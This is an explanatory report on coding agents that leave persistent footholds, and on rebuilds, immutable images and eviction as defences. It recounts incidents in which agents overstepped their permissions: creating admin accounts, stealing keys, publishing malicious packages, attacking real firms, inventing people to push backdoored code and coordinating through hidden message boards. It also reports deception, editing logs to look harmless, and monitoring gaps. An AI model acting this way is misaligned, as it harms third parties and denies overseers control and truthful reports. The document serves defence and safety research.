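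The case also provides little evidence about whether the agents had lasting goals. They were mostly trying to pass a test, and overreaching to pass it was enough to produce accounts, plugins and stolen keys.

### OpenAI's remedies and the example environment

OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment training and incident response. High-risk model code must now run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and on the cluster around it. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that such code can still reach. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses them, and extending its monitoring of administrator activity and permissions to all research environments.

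Other software now checks the models' written reasoning for signs of misalignment during training and testing. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true, but the right people also received the alert on 27 June, and they let the run continue. One commenter on LessWrong added that coordination among many agents may not be obvious in any single transcript. The package server's records might have shown it sooner, since all the messages passed through it.

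The new rules for responders address the June decision more directly. OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A separate protocol will treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate, and will specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Under such rules, the people who approved the restart on 7 July would at least have had to consider the message board.

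OpenAI also plans to train its models against such behaviour and to step in during training when misalignment passes a set threshold. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

A company with the example environment can adopt the easier measures without new research. It could give each container its own credential for the package server, valid for one task and limited to downloading. The company could then trace every request to a run and cut off one agent without stopping the rest. Agents at OpenAI left notes using little more than permission to install packages, so restricting credentials is only a partial solution, and someone should also check what accumulates in the cache.

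The company could also divide the agents among several package servers, so that a note or stolen key on one would not reach every agent. This would take some extra storage and maintenance. If agents gain administrator rights on a server, the company should replace the server's signing keys and discard its cache, even if every account looks familiar. OpenAI's second model shutdown is a reason to repeat such checks. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, then found another copy still running and shut it down on 29 July.

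## What agents have done in tests and incidents

No outsider directed the agents that left accounts and code on OpenAI's package server, but most of them were taking a hacking test with the usual safeguards off. Whether other agents would leave footholds without instructions depends on what METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent could carry out, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

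It is fairly easy to show that a coding agent has the means and opportunity to create a simple foothold. Intruders have done so with an ordinary user's permissions, which a coding agent often has from the start. Motive is harder to show, but an agent doesn't need to want lasting access, because it may create a foothold only to finish its task.

### Three agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that came close to ordinary coding work and was inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. In each run, three copies of the same model worked in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to convert the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, but each had a different target language, such as Rust or TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120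 four-hour runs with each model.

The users had asked only for a program in a new language, but every model soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate interference. Agents disabled one another's user accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for and stopped competing processes. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware.

Such a script can keep running after the agent's session ends, which makes it a foothold. Locking an account protects the agent's other changes by shutting out the agents most likely to undo them, though it gives the agent no new access. At least some of the agents had administrator rights on the shared server, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw.

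The conflict ended in a truce in 98 percent of runs with Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent forced the others out or never settled. In many of the truces, agents apologised in commit messages or text files, removed their own malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene.

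The truces are encouraging, but they came late. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before the truce and restored their access afterwards. A truce also doesn't prove that the server is clean, since an agent may overlook something it left there hours earlier. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions, a decision that a person should have made.

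Agents with no hostile intent can also leave processes running. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They started background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, these programs made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for a code branch. So a defender who finds an unrequested background service should check other machines where the same model had a similar task.

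### Accounts left for later agents at AISI

In July 2026, an agent being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used (AISI, *Incident Report*). The agents' task was to attack a simulated network, for example to find protected data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against hacking.

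In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, but the code could otherwise have reached anyone who later installed the project.

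One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents did so. At OpenAI, agents had passed on information and access through a shared internal server. AISI's agents each worked in an isolated virtual machine, and none tried to break out, but they did the same through GitHub, a public website. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

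The 10 runs were not independent, because later agents reused these accounts. They make up 8 percent of all runs, but AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by one agent. An agent that started with no messages to find might behave this way less often.

The unsanctioned activity started on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, though such monitoring might have caught the agents sooner.

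AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the test. Nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders, and AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### Anthropic's four incidents

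Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July, then found a fourth in August that this search had missed. It next searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe.

All four incidents happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

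| Model | What it did | What could outlast the session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI to reach its fictional target | The package and the account that published it |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down | A remote-control script on that system |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Accounts it found there, which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created |
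| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after it failed to abort its task | Changed settings that made the system easier to access |

The PyPI package ran on 15 outside machines. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One machine leaked its credentials, which the agent used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the agent was preparing another when its session timed out.

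The internal research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Even when a model stops an attack, any script it has left on the victim's machine stays there.

Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It also found that they never tried to conceal what they had done. These findings cover only these four incidents. At AISI, the agent behind the open-source attack edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged it. Anthropic had not yet assessed the AISI transcripts of Mythos 5.

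Anthropic also had to revise its first account of the models' motives. In July, it said that Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic then showed the outputs from the PyPI incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs were signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after about 1 percent of its actions.

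Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and says its own claims about the model's beliefs were too strong. Defenders should be equally careful about accepting an agent's explanation of why it left a foothold. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

### How far better tasks and training would help

If agents leave footholds mainly because they are stuck on a task, companies could reduce the problem by giving them solvable tasks, clear limits and a way to stop. Anthropic tested some of these changes by editing the incident transcripts and running the models again:

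- The internal research model could end the exercise without penalty if its environment had failed. It always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.
- Opus 4.7 saw a notice on the real company's system saying that access was not permitted. The share of reruns in which it acted against the company fell from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A direct message from the operator reduced the share to zero.
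- Mythos 5 received a reminder of which systems it could touch. It stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The Opus 4.6 incident also supports giving agents a way to abort a task. That model tried to abort its task eight times, but an error in the harness prevented it. The Mythos 5 result suggests that an instruction can become less effective during a long session, so a company shouldn't rely on an instruction file to prevent an action when it could remove the permission instead.

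Training also affects how agents behave. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Employees found another version, trained without these exercises, much more usable, so Anthropic released that one, but it now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on a wider set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, and the released model averaged 4.1.

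Anthropic also tested models on simulated software, data and infrastructure work that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. The results are particularly relevant to coding agents because nobody had asked the models to hack anything. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 70 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 percent, compared with 15 percent for the newer Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. The same tendency to bypass limits can lead a model to try to leave a sandbox or to establish persistence, though trying to leave does not itself establish persistence.

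The newer models did less well in simulated hacking exercises with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a backdoored package, in 82 percent of runs. Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

Training can also make agents more dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks, and that version carried out a simulation of the attack on Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of the company's released models did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and kept some paused until staff could review them by hand.

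Overreach on a task explains these cases well, and none of them requires a model with a lasting goal. But companies can't prevent all overreach by designing better tasks. In the experiment with three agents, each task was reasonable by itself, and the trouble came from conflicting instructions. Two developers sharing a server could easily give their agents such instructions without knowing it.

### What permissive tests can establish

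Tests with open internet access and no filters are good evidence of what a model can do. They are weaker evidence of how often it would do the same in ordinary coding work, because most developers don't ask their coding agents to attack anything. Anthropic found that the filters in one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

The percentages from the simulated tests are also uncertain. An automated program ran these tests and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in everyday use. In the hacking simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was fake. They might act differently if they believed it was real, but during the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 misjudged whether its environment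 was real.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for serious incidents began with signs of internet access, so it could have missed small footholds, such as a scheduled job in an isolated container or an extra permission in a settings file. Its results therefore don't show how often agents leave them behind. To measure that, a company would have to compare its machines before and after many ordinary tasks.

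METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR took 24 of the cases from public documents and believes most of these happened in real use. Another 18 came from its own tests of models' abilities, and companies shared the other two anonymously.

In 25 of the cases, the agent both exceeded its permissions and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it. However, METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's documents, which reflects how much Anthropic publishes and doesn't show that its models behave worse.

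### How Anthropic rates a rogue deployment

Developers' risk assessments focus on a larger kind of foothold, an agent that keeps running. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) includes a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model starts another instance of itself with weaker safeguards and that instance works unmonitored on Anthropic's systems for a sustained period. The new instance could run on its own chips or use privileged access to the company's model service. Anthropic deals separately with deployments that last less than a few days.

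Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* listed the factors that make this unlikely and rated how much assurance each provides. Anthropic revised the ratings in April for Mythos Preview.

| Mitigating factor | February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The model probably wouldn't start a rogue deployment | Moderate | Weak |
| The model probably wouldn't use one for harm | No separate rating | Moderate |
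| Monitoring and related safeguards | Weak | Weak |
| Staff would notice unexpected use of computing power | Weak | Weak |

In April, Anthropic became less confident that Mythos Preview wouldn't start a rogue deployment, even though it considered the model its best-aligned to date. Anthropic reasoned that a model might start one to help finish a task, for example by getting around a permission or usage limit. The incidents involved the same kind of overreach. Anthropic's main remaining reassurance was that the model probably wouldn't then use the deployment to cause harm.

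Watching for unexpected use of computing power would not reveal smaller footholds, such as a dormant account or key.

On 14 August, Anthropic published a new assessment that raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, quotes Anthropic's explanation that its arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but that it chose the higher rating because of increased uncertainty.

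The rating concerns catastrophic harm, not how often agents leave accounts or scripts behind. The assessment covers events only up to 15 July, ten days before the activity at AISI began.

thezvi accepts that Anthropic would probably detect a rogue deployment as large as the one it defines, but doubts the company's more general confidence that it would notice misbehaving models. Anthropic found its first three incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts. This objection seems right, and it applies even more to footholds that are much smaller than a rogue deployment.

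### METR's assessment of four companies

METR assessed the same danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

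According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Their weaknesses included strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking extreme action to gain long-term power. Anthropic's findings from its four incidents agree with this, although METR relied partly on information from the companies it was assessing.

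METR acknowledges that companies could withdraw without public notice and could remove private information from the published text, though they could not veto the final report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

The assessment covers models from early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late in the year. The July incident at OpenAI fits the earlier finding fairly well, since responders shut down the agents' own containers within a day of starting to investigate. However, other footholds had lasted longer while nobody was looking for them, so persistence depends on how soon someone starts a search as well as on whether the deployment can survive one.

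### Does the motive matter once a foothold exists?

An account works the same way whether an agent created it to pass a test or to gain lasting control. At AISI, agents used accounts they had not created, which an outside intruder could also have used. A defender deciding whether to remove a foothold therefore has little reason to consider why the agent left it.

An agent with an innocent aim can also leave behind code that is hard to remove. The agents in Anthropic's three-agent experiment were only trying to finish a programming task, but they wrote scripts that kept stopping competing processes. If a developer had tried to restore one of the other versions of the program, the scripts might have stopped that version too.

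The agent's motive matters more when the defender has to decide what else to look for. An agent that overreached on one task probably left changes connected with that task, so the user's request and the harness's logs are a good place to start. But if the agent wanted lasting access, it would have reason to create footholds in several unrelated places and to replace any that someone removed.

An agent's motive also affects whether it can help with the clean-up. Many agents in Anthropic's experiment removed their own code and explained what they had done. An agent's list of its changes could save an investigator time, but the investigator should check it against independent records, because an agent trying to keep access could omit some changes.

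Most of the evidence from 2026 points to overreach, but a defender usually can't be sure of the motive in a particular case. It is safer to assume during the search that other footholds may exist, and to reconsider the motive before letting agents resume work. If the agent was overreaching on a task, the company should correct the task or the permissions before restarting the work. If the evidence suggests that the model has a lasting goal, correcting one task won't be enough, and the company should stop using that model until it understands the cause.

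## Rebuilding machines and using immutable images

A company that finds one unrequested script on a machine can rarely be sure there isn't another. Rebuilding the machine or container, by wiping it and restarting it from a trusted image, removes whatever the agent left there, whether or not anyone had found it. Many companies now do this routinely.

### What happens in a rebuild

For the container in the example environment, a rebuild goes roughly like this:

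1. The system that manages the containers stops every process in the old one, and the contents of its memory are lost.
2. It deletes the files that the container wrote while it was running.
3. It fetches the image from a registry, a server that stores images, or uses a copy it already has.
4. It starts a new container from the image.
5. It attaches the lasting disk with the home folder and supplies the credentials.
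6. Setup commands clone the repository and install the project's packages.

Stopping the processes and deleting the files removes footholds. But fetching an image, attaching a disk, cloning the repository or installing packages can bring them back, because each adds material from outside the container.

The deletion is thorough because of how containers store files. *Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction* (Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues, 2026) explains that many containers use a file system with several layers, of which only the top one is writable. If a program deletes or replaces one of the image's own files, the top layer records the change and the original stays intact underneath. Discarding the top layer therefore undoes every change to the container's own files.

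An immutable image is one that nobody changes while it is in use. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a summary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's container guide (SP 800-190), describes immutability as the feature that most distinguishes containers from other technologies. To update a program, developers build a new image, test it, sign it and send it to the registry. Automated tools then destroy the running containers and start new ones. A company that releases software this way every day also removes anything left behind in the old containers every day, even if nobody suspects anything.

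However, Chandramouli and colleagues also advise keeping data outside the container, in a database or on a persistent disk, so that the next container can use it. This is sensible engineering, but it assumes that programs and data are fairly distinct. They are less distinct for coding agents, because an agent's notes and settings are stored as data but change what the next agent does.

Restoring a snapshot is different from rebuilding a machine, although the two can look alike. More companies now save a container's running state and resume from it because some programs, such as those that train AI models, take a long time to start, according to Stoyanov and colleagues. The saved state includes the processes that were running at the time, so it can include a foothold.

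### From unreliable servers to "rotate, repave, repair"

Engineers first recommended regular rebuilding for reliability. In *Phoenix Server*, Martin Fowler (2012) suggested regularly destroying servers and rebuilding them from scratch to counter configuration drift, the unrecorded changes that build up on a server over the years. Tools that re-apply a standard configuration are faster and less disruptive, but they correct only the settings they manage. Fowler recommended using these tools alongside regular rebuilding.

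In *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, Chad Fowler (2013) went further and proposed never changing a server after creating it. To upgrade a server, the team builds a new one and throws the old one away. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits this post with coining the term "immutable infrastructure".

The old servers that Chad Fowler describes resemble compromised ones. They have scheduled jobs in unexpected places, doing important work that only one person knows about. Someone edits a configuration file during an outage and forgets to record the change. No intruder made these changes, but an overreaching agent might make similar ones to finish a task, and a rebuild removes both for the same reason.

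The security argument came a few years later, in VMware's *The Three R's of Enterprise Security*. Its author, Justin Smith, worked at the cloud software company Pivotal, and Devopedia's *Three Rs of Security* dates the post to April 2016. Smith recommended three practices:

- **Rotate:** replace credentials every few minutes or hours.
- **Repave:** rebuild every server and application every few hours from a known good state.
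- **Repair:** install security updates within hours of their release.

Smith argued that a long-running attack needs time, credentials and flawed software, and that companies provide all three when they avoid change. Security teams then spend money on monitoring tools, which often flag ordinary updates as attacks. Staff end up ignoring the alerts or putting off the updates, both of which help an attacker.

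Pivotal sold tools for repaving, and Smith acknowledged the bias. At the time, those tools could rebuild every virtual machine every few hours, though not by default, and automated credential handling was unfinished. Thoughtworks' *The three Rs of security* (2018) listed the approach among practices the consultancy thought companies should assess.

Repaving has since become routine wherever companies run short-lived containers. Many of the npm tokens leaked by the second Shai-Hulud worm still worked a week later, which suggests that credential rotation has spread less.

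Smith was too dismissive of monitoring. After OpenAI rebuilt the package server in July 2026, agents soon started a new message board on it. More frequent rebuilds would have erased each board sooner, but would not have shown that agents kept creating them.

### What each kind of reset leaves in place

People use "reset" to mean several different operations. *Kubernetes and Cloud Native Security Associate (KCSA)*, a set of course notes from the training company KodeKloud, reproduces a threat model for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. The model sorts footholds by what they survive. The simplest kind disappears when the container restarts. A foothold on an attached disk survives that restart, and one on the host, the machine that runs the containers, can also survive a restart of the host. Stolen service tokens or certificates can give an intruder control through the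 Kubernetes management interface.

Applied to the example environment, the same reasoning gives this table:

| Reset | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the same container | Running processes | Every file, including those the agent wrote |
| Replacing the container | Processes and the container's own files | The home folder; anything on the host |
| Reimaging the host | The host's operating system and programs | Firmware; data that someone restores from a backup |
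| Replacing the hardware | Firmware as well | Data that someone restores from a backup |

None of these resets deletes an account on the package server, revokes a copied key or reverts a change in the shared repository. If an agent works in a disposable container, its foothold is most likely to last in one of those places.

### An illustration: how long a foothold lasts

Suppose a company rebuilds a machine every T hours, and a foothold appears on it at a random moment. The wait until the next rebuild is between zero and T hours, so the foothold lasts T/2 hours on average.

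Now suppose that each rebuild brings the foothold back with probability p, independently of earlier rebuilds. Every return adds another T hours. The chance of at least one return is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The average number of returns is the sum p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1−p). The mean lifetime is therefore

T/2 + T·p/(1−p)

| Chance of return (p) | Mean lifetime, daily rebuilds (T = 24) | Mean lifetime, hourly rebuilds (T = 1) |
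|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 30 minutes |
| 0.5 | 36 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 0.9 | 228 hours (9.5 days) | 9.5 hours |
| 0.99 | 2,388 hours (99.5 days) | 99.5 hours |

The means conceal a wide spread. At p = 0.9, about 48 percent of footholds outlast seven rebuilds, and about 4 percent outlast thirty.

A middling value of p could describe a CI runner that only sometimes loads a contaminated cache.

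The formula fits most of the footholds in the earlier cases badly, because their returns are not independent. A change in the shared repository, for example, comes back at every rebuild until someone reverts it. While the source remains, p is close to 1 and the formula gives an enormous or infinite lifetime, so the useful number is the time until somebody cleans the source.

Suppose an agent's change to the repository puts a foothold on the machine, and someone reverts the change 30 days later. The next rebuild removes the foothold, on average half a rebuild interval after the revert. The foothold lasts an average of 30.5 days with daily rebuilds and 30 days and half an hour with hourly rebuilds. Switching from daily to hourly rebuilds therefore saves less than half a day, whereas finding the change a week earlier would save a week.

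Averaging over different footholds is misleading for the same reason. If half of them never return and half always do, the overall return rate after the first rebuild is 0.5, but the mean lifetime isn't 36 hours, because it depends almost entirely on how soon somebody finds the source of the ones that return.

The assumption of a random moment doesn't fit every case either. In the example environment, each container lasts for one task, so a foothold in the container's own files lasts only until that task ends.

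Harm can also occur before a machine is rebuilt. The worm in Postman's build and the agents that created administrator accounts at OpenAI both needed less than half an hour, so even hourly rebuilds would often have come too late to stop them. This is why Smith paired repaving with credentials that expire quickly.

### Cases where a patch or a reset was not enough

Since at least October 2022, intruders had been exploiting a flaw in email-filtering appliances made by the security company Barracuda. Barracuda issued a patch in May 2023, but in June it told customers with compromised appliances to replace them, whatever patches they had installed. Mandiant, which investigated for Barracuda, suspected a group that spies for China. Mandiant later reported that the group had put code into the configuration data of some appliances, so a customer who restored a backup of that data could have infected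 the replacement.

A patch fixes the vulnerability an intruder used, but it doesn't remove what the intruder left behind. Likewise, updating a package inside a running container leaves an agent's other changes in place. Replacing a container is far easier than replacing an appliance, so there is little reason to patch a suspect one and keep it.

The danger from backups applies even more directly to the home folder in the example environment, which works like a backup that the company restores into every new container. The current US government guide to handling incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to check backups and other restoration material for signs of compromise before using them. An agent's settings folder ought to get the same check, though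 few companies would think of it as restoration material.

Malware is harder to remove from firmware, the software built into a machine's hardware. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, malware that an espionage group had written into the firmware that starts a computer. Neither reinstalling the operating system nor replacing the hard disk removed it. Nelson and colleagues accept that an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system when the intruder is highly sophisticated and the full extent of its methods is unknown.

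A container has no firmware of its own. To change the host's firmware, an agent would normally have to escape the container, gain administrator rights on the host and bypass any firmware protections. On a developer's laptop, the agent may not be running in a container, but it would still usually need administrator rights. In ordinary coding work, an agent is much less likely to establish persistence in firmware than in a settings file.

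If agents control the host or the system that manages the containers, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026, a rebuild run by either one can't be trusted. The company has to find something outside the compromised system that it can trust. Hardware can help. Chandramouli and colleagues describe a design in which a security chip anchors a chain of cryptographic checks, from the machine's boot software through to the container images.

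### Tampering with the image

If the image itself contains a foothold, every rebuild installs it again. MITRE's *Implant Internal Image* (2019), technique T1525 in ATT&CK, describes how an intruder already inside an organisation can persist by altering an image in the organisation's own registry. MITRE notes that this can give lasting access if the deployment tool always uses the latest image.

Taking the latest image is also standard advice. Chandramouli and colleagues suggest that organisations configure their tools to take it automatically, so that security updates reach every container. A company can still get these updates while having its tools accept a new image only if the trusted build system has signed it. Alternatively, it can specify an exact image by its hash and update the hash through a reviewed change, which gives more control but slows updates.

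MITRE recommends periodic integrity checks, signed images, and tight limits on who may create or change an image. Its *Detection Strategy for T1525* (2025) suggests watching for new versions from unrecognised users and for a short gap between an image's creation and its use. The short gap is a weak signal in a company that releases automatically, because legitimate images are also used soon after they are built. The user is a much better signal. If only the build system's account should send images to the registry, an image from any other account should trigger an alert.

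A machine that checked each image's signature before starting it would have rejected the altered image that agents left in OpenAI's package server, as long as the agents could not sign it.

That proviso is why the build system should be separate. The agent may propose a change to the recipe, the file that lists what goes into the image. A person reviews the proposal, and a system that the agent can't log in to then builds, tests and signs the image. The agent's own credentials only allow it to download images. The signing key should stay inside the build system, since a copy within the agent's reach would defeat this separation, as the package server's copied key did at OpenAI.

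A signature shows who signed an image and that nobody has altered it since. Like build provenance, it doesn't show that the contents are safe. The threat model of Stoyanov and colleagues includes an "uninformed insider", an authorised person who deploys a malicious image without realising it. Such an image can keep all its original functions, so users have little reason to suspect it. A coding agent could easily be that insider. If it builds on an unfamiliar public image to solve a problem quickly, and a reviewer approves the change, the build system will sign the result.

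Developers sometimes save a running container as a new image because that is quicker than writing down how they set it up. Every container started from that image then contains whatever was in the original, including anything left over from an agent's session. A company that relies on rebuilds should create images only from build files, such as Dockerfiles.

### Removing every foothold at once

After an incident, responders have to remove every foothold and all the access an intruder holds, which takes more than rebuilding one machine. This stage is called eviction. The most detailed public instructions for it are CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*. CISA published them in May 2021, after Russia's foreign intelligence service had put malicious code into Orion, SolarWinds' network management product, and used it to enter the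 networks of US government agencies.

Under the guidance, agencies determine the extent of the intrusion before they remove anything. Otherwise, an intruder who still holds one system can use it to get back into systems responders have just cleaned. Agencies work out which systems trust one another, which credentials were on the compromised machines and which systems those credentials reached. If an agency can't confirm that all the activity on those credentials was harmless, it should assume the intruder had the most powerful ones. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines nobody checked.

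The removal then follows a fixed order, which CISA tells agencies to complete in full. In outline:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Reset, twice, the account whose key protects login tickets across the Windows network.
3. Remove the known malware.
4. Rebuild the machines that the intruder altered.
5. Change passwords, keys and other secrets.
6. Verify that every step is complete on every system, and only then reconnect.

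CISA expected agencies to be offline for three to five days.

The guidance does not explain the whole sequence, but the logic is fairly clear. Disconnecting first stops the intruder from reacting during the work. Removing footholds together matters because the intruder can use any that remain to restore the others, and because removing them one by one warns the intruder. Changing the secrets after the rebuilds keeps the new secrets off machines that are still compromised.

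Coding agents' tokens often work from anywhere, so responders should usually revoke a stolen token as soon as possible and wait for clean machines only before issuing a new one. The 2026 worm was an exception because it deleted the victim's home folder when a token stopped working, so responders had to disable the worm before revoking the token.

Jermaine Roebuck, who led threat hunting at CISA, told MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, that organisations had struggled for years to choose and sequence the steps. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced a free tool, built by MITRE for CISA, that turns a list of observed techniques into a tailored plan. The tool can plan only for techniques that responders have already identified, so it doesn't replace the scoping.

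A company dealing with its own agent has a big advantage over the agencies because it can stop the agent. A human intruder can watch the investigation and respond, but a paused agent can't, so responders don't have to choose between acting quickly and learning more. Nelson and colleagues warn that leaving an intruder active to gather evidence can be dangerous, and responders seldom have a reason to take that risk with an agent. However, pausing the agent doesn't pause its scheduled jobs, and other agents may already be using the notes or accounts it left. Responders should therefore pause every agent that shares a service with it.

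How much a company should rebuild or take offline depends on what the agent could reach. If an agent with a download-only credential left a scheduled job in a container, taking the network offline for days would be excessive. If the agent had administrator rights on the package server, the company should assume that anything on the server, and any container that took packages from it, might be affected. CISA similarly advises agencies to reimage a machine that an intruder altered, but says they may not need to if the intruder only read data there.

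Nelson and colleagues say the organisation should check a restored system for signs of compromise and fix the root cause of the incident before putting the system back into use. OpenAI's first clean-up in July did better at checking for compromise than at fixing the root cause.

### Evidence that a rebuild destroys

A rebuild removes the evidence along with the foothold. Stoyanov and colleagues point out that malicious code in containers often runs only in memory and leaves no trace once the container ends. How the container stopped may affect what investigators can still recover. *A Forensic Study of Artifact Persistence in Containerd-Based Kubernetes Workloads* (Alharbi, 2026) tested this by simulating the methods of the intruder group TeamTNT and ending containers in seven different ways.

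Routine rebuilds are the bigger problem for a company that wants to understand its agents. If a container ends before an agent's scheduled job can run, the company never learns that the agent created the job. The same model may then create another on a laptop, where it would run. An InfoQ panel on immutable infrastructure similarly asked whether engineers who can replace a broken server stop looking for the cause.

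Stoyanov and colleagues built a system that records a container's state before it disappears. When a security alert goes off, it takes a rapid series of snapshots, each containing only the parts of memory that have changed since the last. The snapshots also capture the running processes, the network connections and the writable file layer. Each one includes the hash of the one before, so investigators can tell if someone has altered the series. In tests on real applications, the snapshots captured short-lived processes and decrypted data that logs and single snapshots had missed. The researchers describe the effect on performance as minimal.

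The design relies on an alert, which an agent's quiet change to a file may not trigger. It also relies on the host being uncompromised, so an agent that had taken over the host could undermine the record.

Snapshots create a risk of their own because they often contain passwords, tokens and session keys. The session records stolen in the Cursor attack had the same problem. A company that keeps snapshots should restrict who can read them and revoke any credentials they contain.

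Most tasks don't justify a full record of memory. A simpler routine is to save each container's writable layer before deleting the container, and store it with the harness's logs somewhere the agent can't write. That layer holds the files the agent added or changed in the container itself, but not those on attached disks, so the company would have to copy the home folder separately.

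## Comparing configurations with a trusted baseline

A rebuild doesn't reach the home folder, the shared repository or the accounts on the package server. To find a foothold in those places, a company can use configuration diffing, which compares a system's present settings with a trusted record called the baseline. The method has four steps:

1. Record the baseline by listing the files, accounts and settings that matter, with a hash of each file.
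2. Make the same record again, on a schedule or whenever something changes.
3. List everything that differs between the two records.
4. Decide whether each difference was authorised.

Software can do the first three steps easily. The fourth is much harder, especially when coding agents change settings all day as part of their work.

### Tripwire

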